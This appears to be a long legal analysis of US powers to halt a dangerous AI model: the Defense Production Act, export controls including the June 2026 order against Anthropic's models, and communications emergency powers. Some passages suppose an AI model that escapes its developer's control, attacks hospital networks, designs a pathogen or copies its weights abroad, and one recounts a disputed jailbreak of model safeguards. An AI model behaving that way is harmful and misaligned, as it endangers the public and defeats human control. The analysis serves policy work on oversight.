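The President has delegated the allocations power to several departments. The Commerce Department handles most industrial goods. Its Bureau of Industry and Security set the present procedures in *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014), which carried out a 2009 law requiring agencies to publish standards for using the power.

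Those rules, titled *Allocation Actions* in the Code of Federal Regulations, provide for three types of order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for future defense orders, an allotment limits how much of something a company may put to a given use, and a directive requires a company to take or refrain from certain actions. Examples of directives in 15 C.F.R. § 700.33 include orders to "stop or reduce production of an item" and to "prohibit the use of selected materials, services, or facilities." An order telling an operator not to use certain accelerators for two weeks would fit the second example.

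The order requires little paperwork. The department can send a directive, signed digitally by an official, straight to the company. It has to describe the required action, give specific start and end dates, and include a standard sentence certifying the order for national defense use. The company must comply. If it cannot comply fully, it must immediately notify the department, explain why, and do as much as it can until the department changes or cancels the order. Anyone who willfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison, much less than the 20 years possible under IEEPA.

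Other parts of the same rules are less helpful for ordering a halt. Under § 700.30, the department may use allocations only when the priorities power cannot secure enough of a material, service or facility for national defense, or when using that power would severely disrupt the civilian economy for a long time. Both conditions presuppose a shortage, but a government trying to stop a dangerous model does not need more chips. The rules also require the department to spread the burden equitably among suppliers and forbid it to make anyone give up "a disproportionate share of the civilian market." A directive that closed all of one company's data centers and left its competitors running would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

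The department must also write a plan before it issues any order. The plan must include a written determination that the program the allocation supports is necessary or appropriate for national defense. Under the executive order that delegates these powers, the Secretary of Homeland Security makes that determination for programs that are neither military nor energy-related. The plan must also describe the situation, state the objective, list the companies affected, set out the terms of the orders, and assess the effect on the civilian market. Officials could write a plan for a single data center in a day, perhaps a few hours if they had a draft ready. An honest plan for a nationwide halt would take much longer.

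The department can quickly rewrite its own rules, but not the statute. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges have decided for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. The rules' definition of a directive, which includes a stop, is therefore only an argument about what "allocate" means.

### When the President must make extra findings

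Section 4511(b) adds a condition for the broadest orders. Before using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs for it cannot otherwise be met without disrupting its normal distribution enough to cause appreciable hardship. Under the Commerce Department's rules, the Secretary makes both findings in writing and sends them through two White House advisers to the President, who must approve them.

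The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition for any use of Title I. The regulation requires them only for control of the general civilian market, which seems the better reading because the Pentagon routinely places priority orders without them. An order to one operator about one cluster of chips would not control general distribution, so the President could issue it without the findings. A halt of all large AI data centers arguably would require them, because it would determine who in the country could use the chips.

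The President could readily find that AI chips are scarce and critical, but would also have to find that defense needs for the chips cannot otherwise be met. That second finding requires a defense need for the chips, and a pure safety halt involves none.

### From Korean War metals to battery scrap

During the Korean War, the government used the allocations power to ration aluminum, copper and other metals between military and civilian production. A manufacturer that received no copper for a civilian product had to stop making it.

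A closer precedent is the War Production Board's October 1942 order closing gold mines that it considered nonessential. The Board acted under a wartime statute with nearly the same wording on allocations as the Act. Congress reused that wording when it passed the Act in 1950, so the government could argue that Congress understood allocation to include closing a business. The challenger would answer that the Board closed the mines so that miners and equipment could move to metals the military needed. On that view, an allocation can stop one use of a resource only in order to free it for another.

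Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a law professor at Syracuse University and former chief judge of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who found that officials had barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Baker described its language as the sort that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching." The main exception to this disuse was the COVID-19 pandemic, when both the Trump and Biden administrations used the power to keep medical supplies in the country.

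The Commerce Department revived the power in August 2026. On July 30 President Trump determined that certain recoverable minerals were scarce and essential to national defense (Presidential Determination No. 2026–19, cited in Beveridge & Diamond's *New U.S. Restrictions on Export of Black Mass from Recycling Lithium-Ion Batteries*, 2026). A week later the department published a directive under § 700.33 covering tungsten scrap and "black mass," the shredded remains of lithium-ion batteries. For one year from August 27, 2026, American sellers must sell all of these materials to American buyers unless the department grants an exception. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Restricts Exports of Black Mass, Tungsten Waste and Scrap* (2026) notes that asking for an exception does not suspend the duty to comply, and that customs officers may detain shipments.

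This order partly supports the government's case for a halt. It is a prohibition, it binds an entire class of companies, and the department skipped the usual public comment by citing urgent and compelling circumstances. But four weeks passed between the President's determination and the first day of enforcement. The order also rested on a real shortage, and it prohibited foreign sales to give American factories more material. No one has yet used the allocations power to stop an activity solely because it was dangerous.

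A court could most easily uphold a halt directive if the government needed the computing power for something else. For example, if an AI system were attacking hospital networks and federal cyber defenders needed thousands of accelerators to find and repair the flaws it was exploiting, a directive could stop the system by diverting its cluster to that work. Section 700.33 expressly mentions diverting facilities "from one purpose to another," and there would be a real shortage of computing power. Without such a need, a judge would have to accept that "allocate" includes allocating a resource to no one, and the Act's history gives little support for that reading.

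### Displacing the job with a priority order

The government could also use the priorities power to buy the computing time itself and displace the dangerous job from the chips.

The government would do this with a rated order, a contract that carries a priority rating in support of an approved defense program. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Priorities and Allocations* describes two ratings. DO orders take precedence over ordinary commercial work, and DX orders, which the Pentagon reserves for its most urgent programs, take precedence over everything else. A company must set other work aside if it cannot otherwise fill a rated order on time. If an agency rented all 10,000 accelerators in a cluster, the operator would have to cancel whatever its commercial customers were running there. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, two days would cost the government $1.44 million.

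This method has advantages. The priorities power is well established, and the operator gets its normal price. Section 707, which gives immunity to people who comply with orders under the Act, would protect the operator if the displaced customer sued. In an emergency, an agency can require a company to accept or reject the order within as little as six hours.

But the contract has to be for something the government needs. An agency that rented 10,000 chips and left them idle would have trouble naming a defense program that the order supported, and a judge might treat the purchase as a disguised shutdown. Because the order applies to the chips and not to the customer's job, the customer could also move the job to another provider, and the government would have to buy capacity there too. Using the chips for defensive cyber work or to test the model in question would make the purchase more credible,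 just as it would for a directive.

### Whether a vendor can be made to build an off switch

The government might also try to use the Act to make Nvidia or AMD build a remote off switch. The priorities power lets the President require "acceptance and performance" of a defense contract by anyone capable of performing it. The legal question is whether that includes a contract for a product the company does not sell.

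The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency have taken the broad view that the Act can compel a company to supply a product it does not ordinarily make. The text offers some support, since it requires only that the company be capable of filling the order and does not mention its usual products. Nvidia could probably write the firmware, since its staff reportedly told Representative Foster that a location check was feasible.

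Baker takes the narrow view, arguing that if Congress meant to make companies accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily supply, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law." The major questions doctrine supports this reading, because the word "capable" is hardly a clear authorization.

The Commerce Department's rules partly support Baker. Under 15 C.F.R. § 700.13(c), a company may reject a rated order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. But the rule applies "unless otherwise directed by Commerce," so the department evidently believed it could override the exemption. The department could cite that clause against a company that relied on the rule, but the clause would not help in court if the statute did not authorize the order.

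A vendor's lawyers would probably win this argument, because writing an off switch for a chip that has none is a new engineering project. The government could still use the Act to stop services that vendors already provide, for example by prohibiting a vendor from renewing a software license or delivering updates to a particular data center. Such a directive would avoid the dispute between Baker and the agencies.

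### The threat against Anthropic

The Pentagon came close to testing these arguments in February 2026. Anthropic's defense contract ruled out using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had directed that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use." On February 24, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

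Rozenshtein, writing the next day, distinguished two demands that Hegseth might make. One was that Anthropic supply its existing model without the contractual restrictions. The government would argue that this was the same product on different terms, and that the allocations power lets the President set conditions. Anthropic would argue that the restrictions were part of the service and that it sold no unrestricted version. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocations language arguably favored the government, but he quoted Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, as saying that neither side's argument was "a slam dunk."

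Hegseth might instead require Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the restrictions from the model itself. Rozenshtein considered this much more like demanding a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology, but it would face the same objections that Baker raised. Rozenshtein compared the demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One magistrate judge refused to order Apple to help, although the government relied on a much weaker statute in that case.

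The same distinction applies to a halt. An order to suspend a customer's account resembles supplying Claude on new terms, because the cloud company already has the controls it needs. An order to build an off switch resembles retraining. A halt would be harder to justify in one respect, because the Act is for obtaining useful products for the military. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, whereas a halt order would stop a model from being used.

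No court ruled on these questions, because the Pentagon instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein argued that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat to use the Act was credible enough to change the company's behavior. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already agreed to the Pentagon's terms, though Anthropic did not. In an emergency, a cloud company with no stake in a customer's computing job might well stop it after a phone call that mentioned the Act, and no judge would review whether the order was legal.

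### Arranging a halt in advance

Many of these difficulties would disappear if companies had agreed beforehand to stop when asked. Section 708 of the Act (50 U.S.C. § 4558) allows competitors to make such agreements under government supervision. Without it, an agreement among rival AI companies to shut down their computing could violate the antitrust laws.

The President or a delegated official must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs. Officials can then bring companies together to negotiate a voluntary agreement and plans of action that specify who does what. The Attorney General must find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not achieve the purpose. Companies that act within an approved agreement have a defense against antitrust claims. They also have a defense against breach-of-contract claims when action under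 the agreement during an emergency was the main cause of the breach. This would protect a cloud company that cut off its customers under such an agreement.

The government has used section 708 of the Act to plan for emergencies before. Under the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement, American shipping companies commit vessels in advance and hand over capacity in stages when the Pentagon activates the agreement. A similar agreement for AI chips could commit operators to stop named categories of jobs within an hour of a government signal. It could also specify who may give the signal, how operators verify it, and when the halt ends. Vendors could agree to develop a shutdown tool, which would avoid the question of whether the government could compel them to.

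An agreement under section 708 takes time to negotiate. President Trump delegated the power to make pandemic agreements in March 2020, and the resulting agreement on medical supplies took effect that August. An AI agreement would need its own finding. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* quotes a June 11, 2026 memorandum to Hegseth in which Trump made a finding in the words of section 708, but that finding concerned munitions and supply chains.

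The agreement would also bind only those who signed it. A company that denied its model was dangerous could decline to join, or join and then refuse to act. Section 708 would work best for cloud companies that are willing to help but fear lawsuits.

### Whether the Act is in force

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and lately Congress has renewed it for only months at a time. It lapsed in October and November 2025. In December 2025, Congress extended it from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Section 2004 of H.R. 6500, a stopgap spending law that President Trump signed on September 2, 2026, extended it again to December 11, 2026. The President could therefore invoke the Act on October 22, when he announced $150 million to increase gasoline and diesel production, according to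 CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026). That announcement concerned financial incentives and did not compel any company to act.

In early December 2026 the Act was still in force but due to expire within days. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on November 30 that another stopgap was the most likely outcome. The administration had suggested that it run to March 31, while some Democrats preferred February. A new stopgap would extend the Act only if Congress again included a provision to do so.

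A longer renewal has stalled. The DPA Modernization Act of 2026, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 on April 15, but no one had introduced a Senate version by August 13. In June the bill's sponsor, Representative Warren Davidson, offered it as an amendment to the annual defense bill, and Representative Gary Palmer offered a plain five-year extension. Neither proposal had become law by September, when Congress extended the Act by ten weeks.

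H.R. 7688 would also limit the President's use of Title I to declared national emergencies, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies. This would delay a halt order by a few hours at most, but it would remove one of the Act's advantages over IEEPA.

If the Act lapsed, the President could not issue new Title I orders. Existing contracts would survive, because the expiry clause preserves any "contract, guarantee, commitment or other obligation" entered into earlier, as quoted in Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. A rated order for computing time would probably qualify, but it is less clear that a halt directive would, because the company receiving it has not entered into anything. Section 708 is permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), so a halt agreement that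 companies had already signed under it would outlast a lapse.

### Case A: a foreign-controlled system on rented chips

In Case A, the Act would be a useful backup to IEEPA. The President can order the American cloud operator directly, and the operator must obey regardless of who the customer is. Unlike an IEEPA order, a Title I order would remain valid even if officials were wrong to suspect a foreign customer.

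A rated order would work better against a cloud operator than in the other cases, because the operator sells computing time to the public and could not reject the order as a service it does not perform. The government would still need a defense use for the chips, or a court willing to accept a directive without one. IEEPA does not require a defense use, so the President should rely on it when the foreign connection is clear.

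### Case B: an American company's own model

The Act matters most in Case B, but a halt order would also be most vulnerable there. The government could issue a directive prohibiting the company from using its own data center. The directive would fit the text of § 700.33 and reach the company within hours. If the company had lost control of the model and wanted it stopped, it would probably welcome the order, but it could also shut the chips down without one.

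If the company refused, it would argue that there is no shortage, that the directive does not allocate its chips to anyone, and that the department has singled it out for a disproportionate burden. If the model was running in the data centers that serve most of its customers, the economic stakes might also be large enough to raise the major questions doctrine. The government's best answer would be a real need for the computing power, but that need would have to last as long as the halt.

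A rated order would be weaker still. Section 700.13(c) also allows a company to reject orders for something it provides only for its own use and has not sold to anyone in the previous two years. A developer that trains models on its own chips and does not rent them out could rely on that exemption unless the department overrode it. Many developers sell access to their models, and the government could buy all of that capacity under a DX rating, but this would displace other customers and leave the dangerous model running.

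### Case C: a copy on American chips abroad

The Act gives the President no power over a foreign operator in its own country. The black mass order shows that a directive can keep goods from leaving the United States, so the President could use one to stop shipments of chips and spare parts. Export controls already do this, and they don't require the government to show a shortage. A directive could also prohibit an American vendor from supporting the operator's machines, but this would add little to what IEEPA allows.

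The Act could matter more if the foreign operator depended on an American cloud company for part of its work, for example to store the model's weights or relay its traffic. A directive could then prohibit the American company from using its facilities for that purpose. But the chips abroad would keep running, and the operator would look for another supplier.

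## Export controls and the June 2026 order to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export control law to make Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful AI models, and within hours the company had switched them off for customers everywhere. No other statute that might support a halt order has produced anything so close to one. The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which BIS administers through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Congress wrote ECRA mainly to keep American goods and know-how from strengthening foreign militaries. The act therefore covers goods and knowledge that reach foreigners, which limits what the department can do under it about chips in the United States.

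### What the export laws reach

The EAR apply to "items," which can be goods, software or technology (information needed to develop, produce or use something). ECRA gives the President power over exports, which take an item out of the United States; reexports, which take it from one foreign country to another; and in-country transfers, which change its user or use within a single foreign country. The power covers both Americans and foreigners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). A chip that a Malaysian company bought lawfully therefore remains under American rules, and the company may need permission to resell it or put it to a different use. The rules also extend to foreign-made goods that contain more than a small share of American content and to some made with American technology, which matters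 because factories in Taiwan make most AI chips.

The "deemed export" rule treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. It exempts permanent residents but covers employees on temporary work visas, and AI companies employ many of them.

The EAR also regulates conduct, even when no item crosses a border. Section 744.6 requires "U.S. persons," a term that includes companies, to get a license before supporting certain activities, including making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, helping the military intelligence services of certain countries, and producing some kinds of advanced chips in China. According to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, "support" includes performing any contract or service that the person knows may assist the activity.

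BIS keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that need a license for some or all destinations, and advanced AI chips are on it. The Bureau can also require a license for an unlisted item because of who will receive it or how they will use it. Information that its owner has published without restriction generally falls outside the EAR, so the rules place few limits on a model whose developer has let anyone download the weights.

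These powers do not plainly forbid an American company from running its own chips in its own building in the United States. Such a company exports nothing, and reexports and in-country transfers by definition happen abroad. Even the strictest chip controls have this limit. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that sellers need a license to export advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company operates. Crowell & Moring (2026) explained that this requirement covers all destinations outside the United States. It would not stop a Chinese company's American subsidiary from buying the same chips for a data center in Virginia.

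### How quickly BIS can act

An agency that wants to impose a new rule normally publishes a proposal and waits for comments. BIS can avoid this delay by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, which notifies it that a particular transaction now requires a license because of the risk that the item will end up in a prohibited use. The duty begins when the company receives notice. Under the EAR, officials can give the notice orally and confirm it in writing within two working days.

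Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes these letters as a fairly regular tool for controlling chip exports to China. The government does not publish them, and they often come before broader public restrictions.

The best-known example is the letter Nvidia received on August 26, 2022, which required a license, effective immediately, to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China and Russia. Nvidia disclosed the letter in a securities filing five days later and warned that it might lose about $400 million in sales that quarter. BIS did not publish general rules on such chips until October. The letter also covered technology for supporting or developing the chips, which threatened Nvidia's own work on the H100 in China. Within a week the government had to give the company permission to continue that work, which shows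 how easily a quickly written order can cover more than officials intend.

BIS has two other fast tools. Under 15 C.F.R. § 750.8, it can suspend or revoke an existing license without notice, as it did in May 2024 with some of Intel's and Qualcomm's licenses to sell to the Chinese company Huawei. Under § 766.24, it can issue a temporary denial order, which cuts a company off from American exports for up to 180 days, without hearing from the company first. BIS can renew the order. It must show that the order is necessary to prevent an "imminent violation" of the export laws, so it cannot issue one on the basis of danger alone.

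### Cutting off a chip that is already running

A denial order also forbids others to service American equipment that the target owns or controls, including by installing, maintaining, repairing or modifying it. For a data center abroad, this means the vendor cannot provide firmware updates, replacement parts or technical help. Sending firmware or technical instructions abroad is an export, so an "is informed" letter could have much the same effect.

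General Prohibition Ten, a separate rule, makes it illegal to sell, finance, service or use an item with knowledge that someone exported it in violation of the EAR. This is the closest the regulations come to banning computing, because anyone who knowingly runs smuggled Nvidia chips is breaking American law, wherever the chips are.

Russian aviation shows how much these prohibitions can accomplish. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, BIS issued denial orders against Aeroflot and other Russian airlines. It also published a list of American-made aircraft that had flown to Russia in apparent violation of the EAR, and warned that anyone who refueled or repaired them in any country risked penalties. The airlines lost many foreign routes and their normal supply of parts, but they kept flying Boeing aircraft inside Russia. A data center under similar prohibitions would probably also keep running,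 deteriorating over months as parts failed.

All these tools forbid actions, and none gives BIS clear power to order Nvidia to send a chip a stop command, even if Nvidia could. BIS could instead put conditions on future sales, as the President could under IEEPA. The Congressional Research Service describes a January 2026 rule under which BIS will consider licenses to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China only if an independent American laboratory has tested them. BIS could similarly require an off switch.

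### The letter of June 12

The order to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which the company received at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It covered the AI model Mythos 5, which is strong at finding security flaws in software, and Fable 5, the version Anthropic offered to the public with safeguards against misuse. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic would need a license before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

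The letter formally left Americans free to use both models. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people had been using the model.

Anthropic complained that the letter did not explain the national security concern in any detail. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) summarizes a report by Reuters, which obtained a copy of the letter. Lutnick had cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, but Anthropic still lacked a technical account of how they might do so.

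The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards are meant to block. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's side as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, a company that both Anthropic and the government trusted, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards that would make a cyber weapon usable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after Anthropic refused.

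Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that it had uncovered a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic added that no current safeguard can stop every jailbreak, so a standard that justified a recall over one narrow failure would block nearly every new model.

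These accounts disagree about how serious the flaw was, and neither side published enough for an outsider to decide. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had little obvious reason to invent a problem, which makes the government's account more credible. But Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and Defense Secretary Hegseth, who was still fighting Anthropic over the Pentagon's terms, publicly celebrated the order. A judge deciding whether the letter was a response to danger or a punishment would want to see the demonstration.

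### How the order ended

The department eased the order in two steps. In a June 26 letter quoted by Tech Policy Press, Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The exemption covered those partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. It did not mention Fable 5. In another letter on June 30, Lutnick lifted the license requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). That evening, in a message reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic announced that it would begin restoring access on July 1.

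The only known lawsuit over the order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a start-up that makes litigation software. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. On June 23 it sued the government in federal court in Washington (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). It asked the judge to vacate the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). Its complaint argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under both ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The department withdrew the requirement a week after Legion filed, and the legal question remained open.

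### Whether using a model counts as an export

When someone uses Fable 5 over the internet, Anthropic's servers receive a question and send back an answer, but the model's weights never leave the company's servers. Under ECRA, the government had to show that this exchange exported something.

The department did not publish its reasoning, but Mayer Brown's lawyers report that the letter cited two provisions. One was ECRA's section on emerging technologies, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows the department to impose interim controls and expressly mentions informing a person that a license is required. That mention helps the government, since Congress evidently had such letters in mind. But the section covers technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process that includes public comment. A challenger could ask when the department put Anthropic's models through that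 process.

The letter also cited 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), under which BIS may require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for finding such a risk. But the regulation names particular countries, while the letter covered every foreigner, including Canadians. The firm found no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

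The letter's legality also depends on what the department meant to control. Of the three possibilities Rozenshtein separates, the weights fit the law best because they are a file of technical data that someone can send abroad. A control on the weights would restrict Anthropic's foreign engineers, who might have access to the file, but would not reach ordinary customers.

The government could also treat the model's answers as the export. The EAR control information needed to develop or use certain items, including some tools for breaking into computers. If a foreign user gets Fable 5 to write such a tool, Anthropic has arguably sent controlled technology abroad. Most answers contain no controlled information, so the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, and that only a complete ban would work. That argument depends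 on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. Mayer Brown adds that the letter did not identify the controlled items that the models were supposedly necessary for.

Past advice from BIS contradicts the broadest possibility, that any remote use of the model is an export. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power through grid or cloud services was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. In several opinions, BIS reasoned that a foreign customer who uses software on an American server receives no export as long as the customer cannot download the software and gets no code, license key or controlled technology. The cloud industry has relied on that advice for years.

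In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill was still pending when Mayer Brown's lawyers wrote at the end of June, and they took it as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power. That inference is reasonable but limited, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that already exists, and a vote in one chamber does not change the meaning of a 2018 law. Still, the bill and the advisory opinions together make the department's broadest reading hard to defend.

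BIS itself seems to have taken a more cautious view by the autumn. On November 19, 2026, it published an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips that they cannot buy. The rule requires a license to ship or transfer chips to data centers that sell large amounts of computing to such companies, although BIS could have declared the rental itself an export. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule narrows the old position on remote computing without fully abandoning it. The rule also removed a Biden-era control on model weights that the Trump administration had never enforced, so the control list no longer has a specific entry for weights. A future order about a model would probably have to come in another letter.

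### From one letter to a licensing practice

The letter to Anthropic changed how other AI companies dealt with the government. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary process for developers to let the government test new models for up to 30 days and disclaimed any intention to create a mandatory license. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the order gave the Commerce Department only a consultative role in designing the tests, and that the letter arrived before the process could have begun.

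Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider release. The administration reportedly finished its framework for these reviews in early August but declined to publish it.

In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Adam Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system and points out that the public does not know which models it covers or who may see the framework. He had made the argument at more length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress. In his view, no single step created a licensing regime, but after what happened to Anthropic no developer could treat a request as optional. Although the Center often criticizes the Trump administration,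 Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. His main point is persuasive, since OpenAI held back a finished product without any legal order. But we cannot tell from his account how much of OpenAI's caution came from the letter, because the company was also negotiating with the government over the new framework.

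The same leverage would strengthen an informal request to stop chips, because a cloud company would now know that a letter could follow within hours.

### What a chip halt would have in common with the Anthropic order

The June order is good evidence that an export-control letter can halt operations quickly. Anthropic disabled the models within hours of receiving the letter, even though it thought the order was mistaken. It had no hearing before it complied, and the first known lawsuit came eleven days later. ECRA largely exempts export decisions from the ordinary rules of court review, which makes a quick challenge harder. An operator that received a letter about its chips would also have to choose between obeying at once and risking prosecution.

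The order also affected far more people than its terms required. The government had authority over foreign users, but Anthropic could not separate them from Americans, so both lost access. A cloud operator might be able to comply more narrowly, because it can usually isolate one customer's account. But if BIS described the forbidden activity vaguely, for example as any computing that might help foreign military intelligence, a cautious operator would probably close more accounts than necessary.

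The case is much weaker evidence that the government could stop hardware. The order did not require Anthropic to turn off any chips, and the company remained free to use the same machines for its other models. Anthropic also had complete control of the system and chose to cooperate. The order did not test the emergencies that make people want a halt power, in which the company may have lost control of the model or may refuse to act. The letter also concerned foreign use of an American technology, a connection that would be missing if the government were worried about the model itself and not about its foreign users.

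### Case A: a foreign-controlled system on rented chips

The Anthropic letter made an American company cut off foreign users, but it is not a precedent for Case A because those users wanted access to an American model. In Case A, the foreign customer brings its own AI system and receives only computing power, and BIS decided in 2009 that the EAR do not cover providing computing power alone. The November 2026 rule does not cover Case A either, because it applies when someone exports chips or transfers them abroad, and the chips in Case A have never left the United States.

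Section 744.6 would be a better basis, because it applies to services. BIS could notify the cloud operator that continuing to rent chips to this customer might support a foreign military intelligence service or a biological weapons program, and therefore required a license. The operator would then have to suspend the account. BIS warned cloud companies in May 2025 guidance that they might need a license to provide computing for training AI models if they knew the models would serve such purposes, and a letter would remove any doubt about what the operator knew.

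Section 744.6 covers only the activities it lists. If the customer were a criminal gang attacking hospitals for ransom, BIS would struggle to connect the rental to a weapons program or a military intelligence service. IEEPA has no such list, so it would remain the stronger choice. A section 744.6 letter would still be useful when officials wanted to act before the President had declared an emergency.

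### Case B: an American company's own model

Export controls could achieve a partial shutdown in Case B. If BIS sent the company a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, the company might well take the model offline for all its customers. This would help if the danger came from what customers did with the model.

The letter would help much less if the model itself were out of control, because it would not require anyone to shut the model down, and the company's American staff could lawfully keep running it on the company's own chips. The letter could also do harm. As Rozenshtein notes, a control on the weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, and the company might lose some of its best engineers during an emergency. An order in Case B should therefore exempt the company's foreign staff from the start, rather than after two weeks, as Lutnick did.

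A government lawyer could also try section 744.6. If the model were designing a pathogen, the lawyer might argue that the company was supporting a biological weapons program by leaving the chips on. ECRA lets the government control the activities of Americans "wherever located" in connection with such weapons. But the regulation is about people who help someone else's program, and a company that has lost control of a computer system is not obviously helping anyone. A court would probably want clearer language before accepting that an export law could close an American data center.

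BIS could also threaten the company with a temporary denial order. The order would not stop domestic computing, but a company with customers and suppliers around the world might shut down the model to avoid losing them. The threat would be lawful only if BIS could show that a violation of the export laws was imminent. It might be able to show this if the model were trying to copy its weights to a server abroad and the company was doing nothing to prevent it.

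### Case C: a copy on American chips abroad

Case C is the closest of the three to what Congress designed export controls to do. American rules still apply to the chips abroad, and the November 2026 rule strengthened them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a foreign data center now needs a license to begin providing large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country, even if its chips arrived lawfully for some other purpose. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance," which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That equals roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Operators may not avoid the threshold by splitting the work among linked sites.

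If a Chinese company were running the copy on more than that number of chips in a Malaysian data center, the data center's operator would be breaking American law unless it had a license. Operators that already had such customers must obtain a license within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or face future export restrictions. The rule would not apply if the operator ran the copy for itself or for a local customer, so BIS would need another legal ground, such as military intelligence use. If the operator had bought smuggled chips, General Prohibition Ten would already forbid it to use them.

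Whether the operator obeyed would depend on what it stood to lose. A commercial cloud company needs the next generation of American chips and could lose access to them, so it might close the customer's account within a day of hearing from BIS. This pressure is probably the most effective tool available under American export law in Case C, and BIS can apply it without the foreign government's help. A smuggler or a military laboratory that has already given up on buying chips openly has much less to lose and would keep its copy running.

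Against those operators, BIS would have to rely on cutting off updates and parts, which would work slowly. If the vendor could someday disable the chips remotely, a ban on all updates would also block the shutdown update unless BIS licensed it. BIS could issue that license the same day, but it would need a different law to make an unwilling vendor send the update.

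## Emergency powers in the Communications Act

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close communications equipment inside the United States, whoever owns it. Export controls give the government little power over an American company's own building, and IEEPA requires a foreign interest in the property, but section 706 has neither limit. However, Congress wrote it for radio stations and telephone lines. A President could probably use it to disconnect a data center from the outside world, but the chips inside would keep computing.

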